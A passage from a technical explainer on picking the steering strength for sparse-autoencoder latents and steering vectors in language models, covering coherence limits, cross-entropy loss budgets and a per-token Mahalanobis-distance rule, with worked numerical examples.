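The two stages need 1,600 combinations of latent and strength, compared with 15,000 for a full grid over every latent. However, the first stage drops any latent that starts to work only above a strength of 0.4 or breaks down below it. The highest coherent strength can also be too high if the behaviour peaks at a lower one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which steers open models including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, avoids this second problem by choosing the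 strength with the most misalignment within the 10% limit.

A limit of 10% incoherent answers would rule out the best setting in the Eiffel Tower study, if a fluency score of 0 counts as incoherent. Answers at that setting were scored 0, 1 or 2 for fluency and averaged 0.78, so at least 22% must have scored 0. Meeting the limit would require a weaker clamp, perhaps one at which the tower seldom appears. A coherence limit also doesn't prevent factual errors, since clamping a refusal latent lowered Phi-3 Mini's exam scores while its text stayed largely coherent.

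### Setting a budget for the model's loss

Measuring how well the steered model predicts ordinary text avoids the need to judge its outputs, which is the resource-intensive part of these searches. Chalnev and colleagues used this measure to put thousands of steering vectors on a common scale before recording their effects. Because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, they adjusted each vector's strength until the cross-entropy loss was 0.5 above the unsteered level. With loss in natural-log units, that increase multiplies perplexity by about 1.65.

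In the three-token bridge example, this rule would stop at a strength of about 1.6, where the model has a 45% chance of writing a concept token. That result looks sensible because all the extra loss in the example comes from the concept. With a real latent, some of the loss may come from unrelated damage, which the rule can't separate from the concept's effect. It would give a strength for a meaningless direction just as it would for a good one. When Chalnev and colleagues evaluated their finished vectors, they varied the strength and scored the resulting text.

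*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* combines a loss budget with a measure of the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau recommend two steps:

1. Find the largest strength before clear degeneration, meaning that the probability has collapsed onto a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt.
2. Between zero and that strength, choose the one at which the concept is most present while the loss in quality stays within a fixed budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

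To choose a strength, a researcher can first run a few unrelated prompts at each candidate strength and compare the next-token probabilities across prompts. This needs no judge and very little generated text. If prompts about cooking and tax law produce nearly the same probabilities, the clamp is too strong. The check catches only severe damage, since answers can loop or lose facts at strengths well below that point.

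The second step still requires a search and a judgement about how much damage is acceptable. The paper gives no limit that applies in every case, and a limit on cross-entropy also restricts the intended effect, because adding the concept to the output itself raises cross-entropy.

### Adapting the strength to each prompt

All of these methods choose one strength for many prompts, although the theory and the two Eiffel Tower prompts both suggest that the best strength varies with the prompt. Searching separately for each request would solve this, but it would require generating hundreds of extra texts per answer.

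*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) calculates the strength directly at each token instead. The researchers collect activations from examples that show the desired behaviour and use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to reduce them to fewer dimensions. They then find the largest strength α that satisfies

D(h + α·v)² ≤ ε²

Here h is the token's activation, v is the steering vector and D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the examples' average relative to their spread in each direction. The threshold ε sets how far from the average the steered activation may go. The condition is a quadratic equation in α, so a formula gives the solution. If no strength brings the activation within the threshold, the method picks the one that brings it closest to the average.

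With one dimension, this rule is a clamp. Suppose the examples average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 2. A token at 1 gets a push of 7, one at 5 gets a push of 3, and one at 9 gets a push of −1, so all three end at 8. With more dimensions, the push also depends on the rest of the activation, so two tokens with the same value along v can get different pushes. An ordinary clamp on a latent doesn't make that adjustment.

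Applying the rule to an SAE latent would require enough text on which the latent is naturally active. The Eiffel Tower latent is active on about 0.007% of tokens, so 10 million tokens would provide only about 700 examples. The researcher would also have to choose the threshold ε. For this latent, adding an amount within its natural range to unrelated text had no visible effect. A strict threshold could therefore keep the strength too low for the tower to appear in the output, and a loose one could allow strengths at which the text breaks down.
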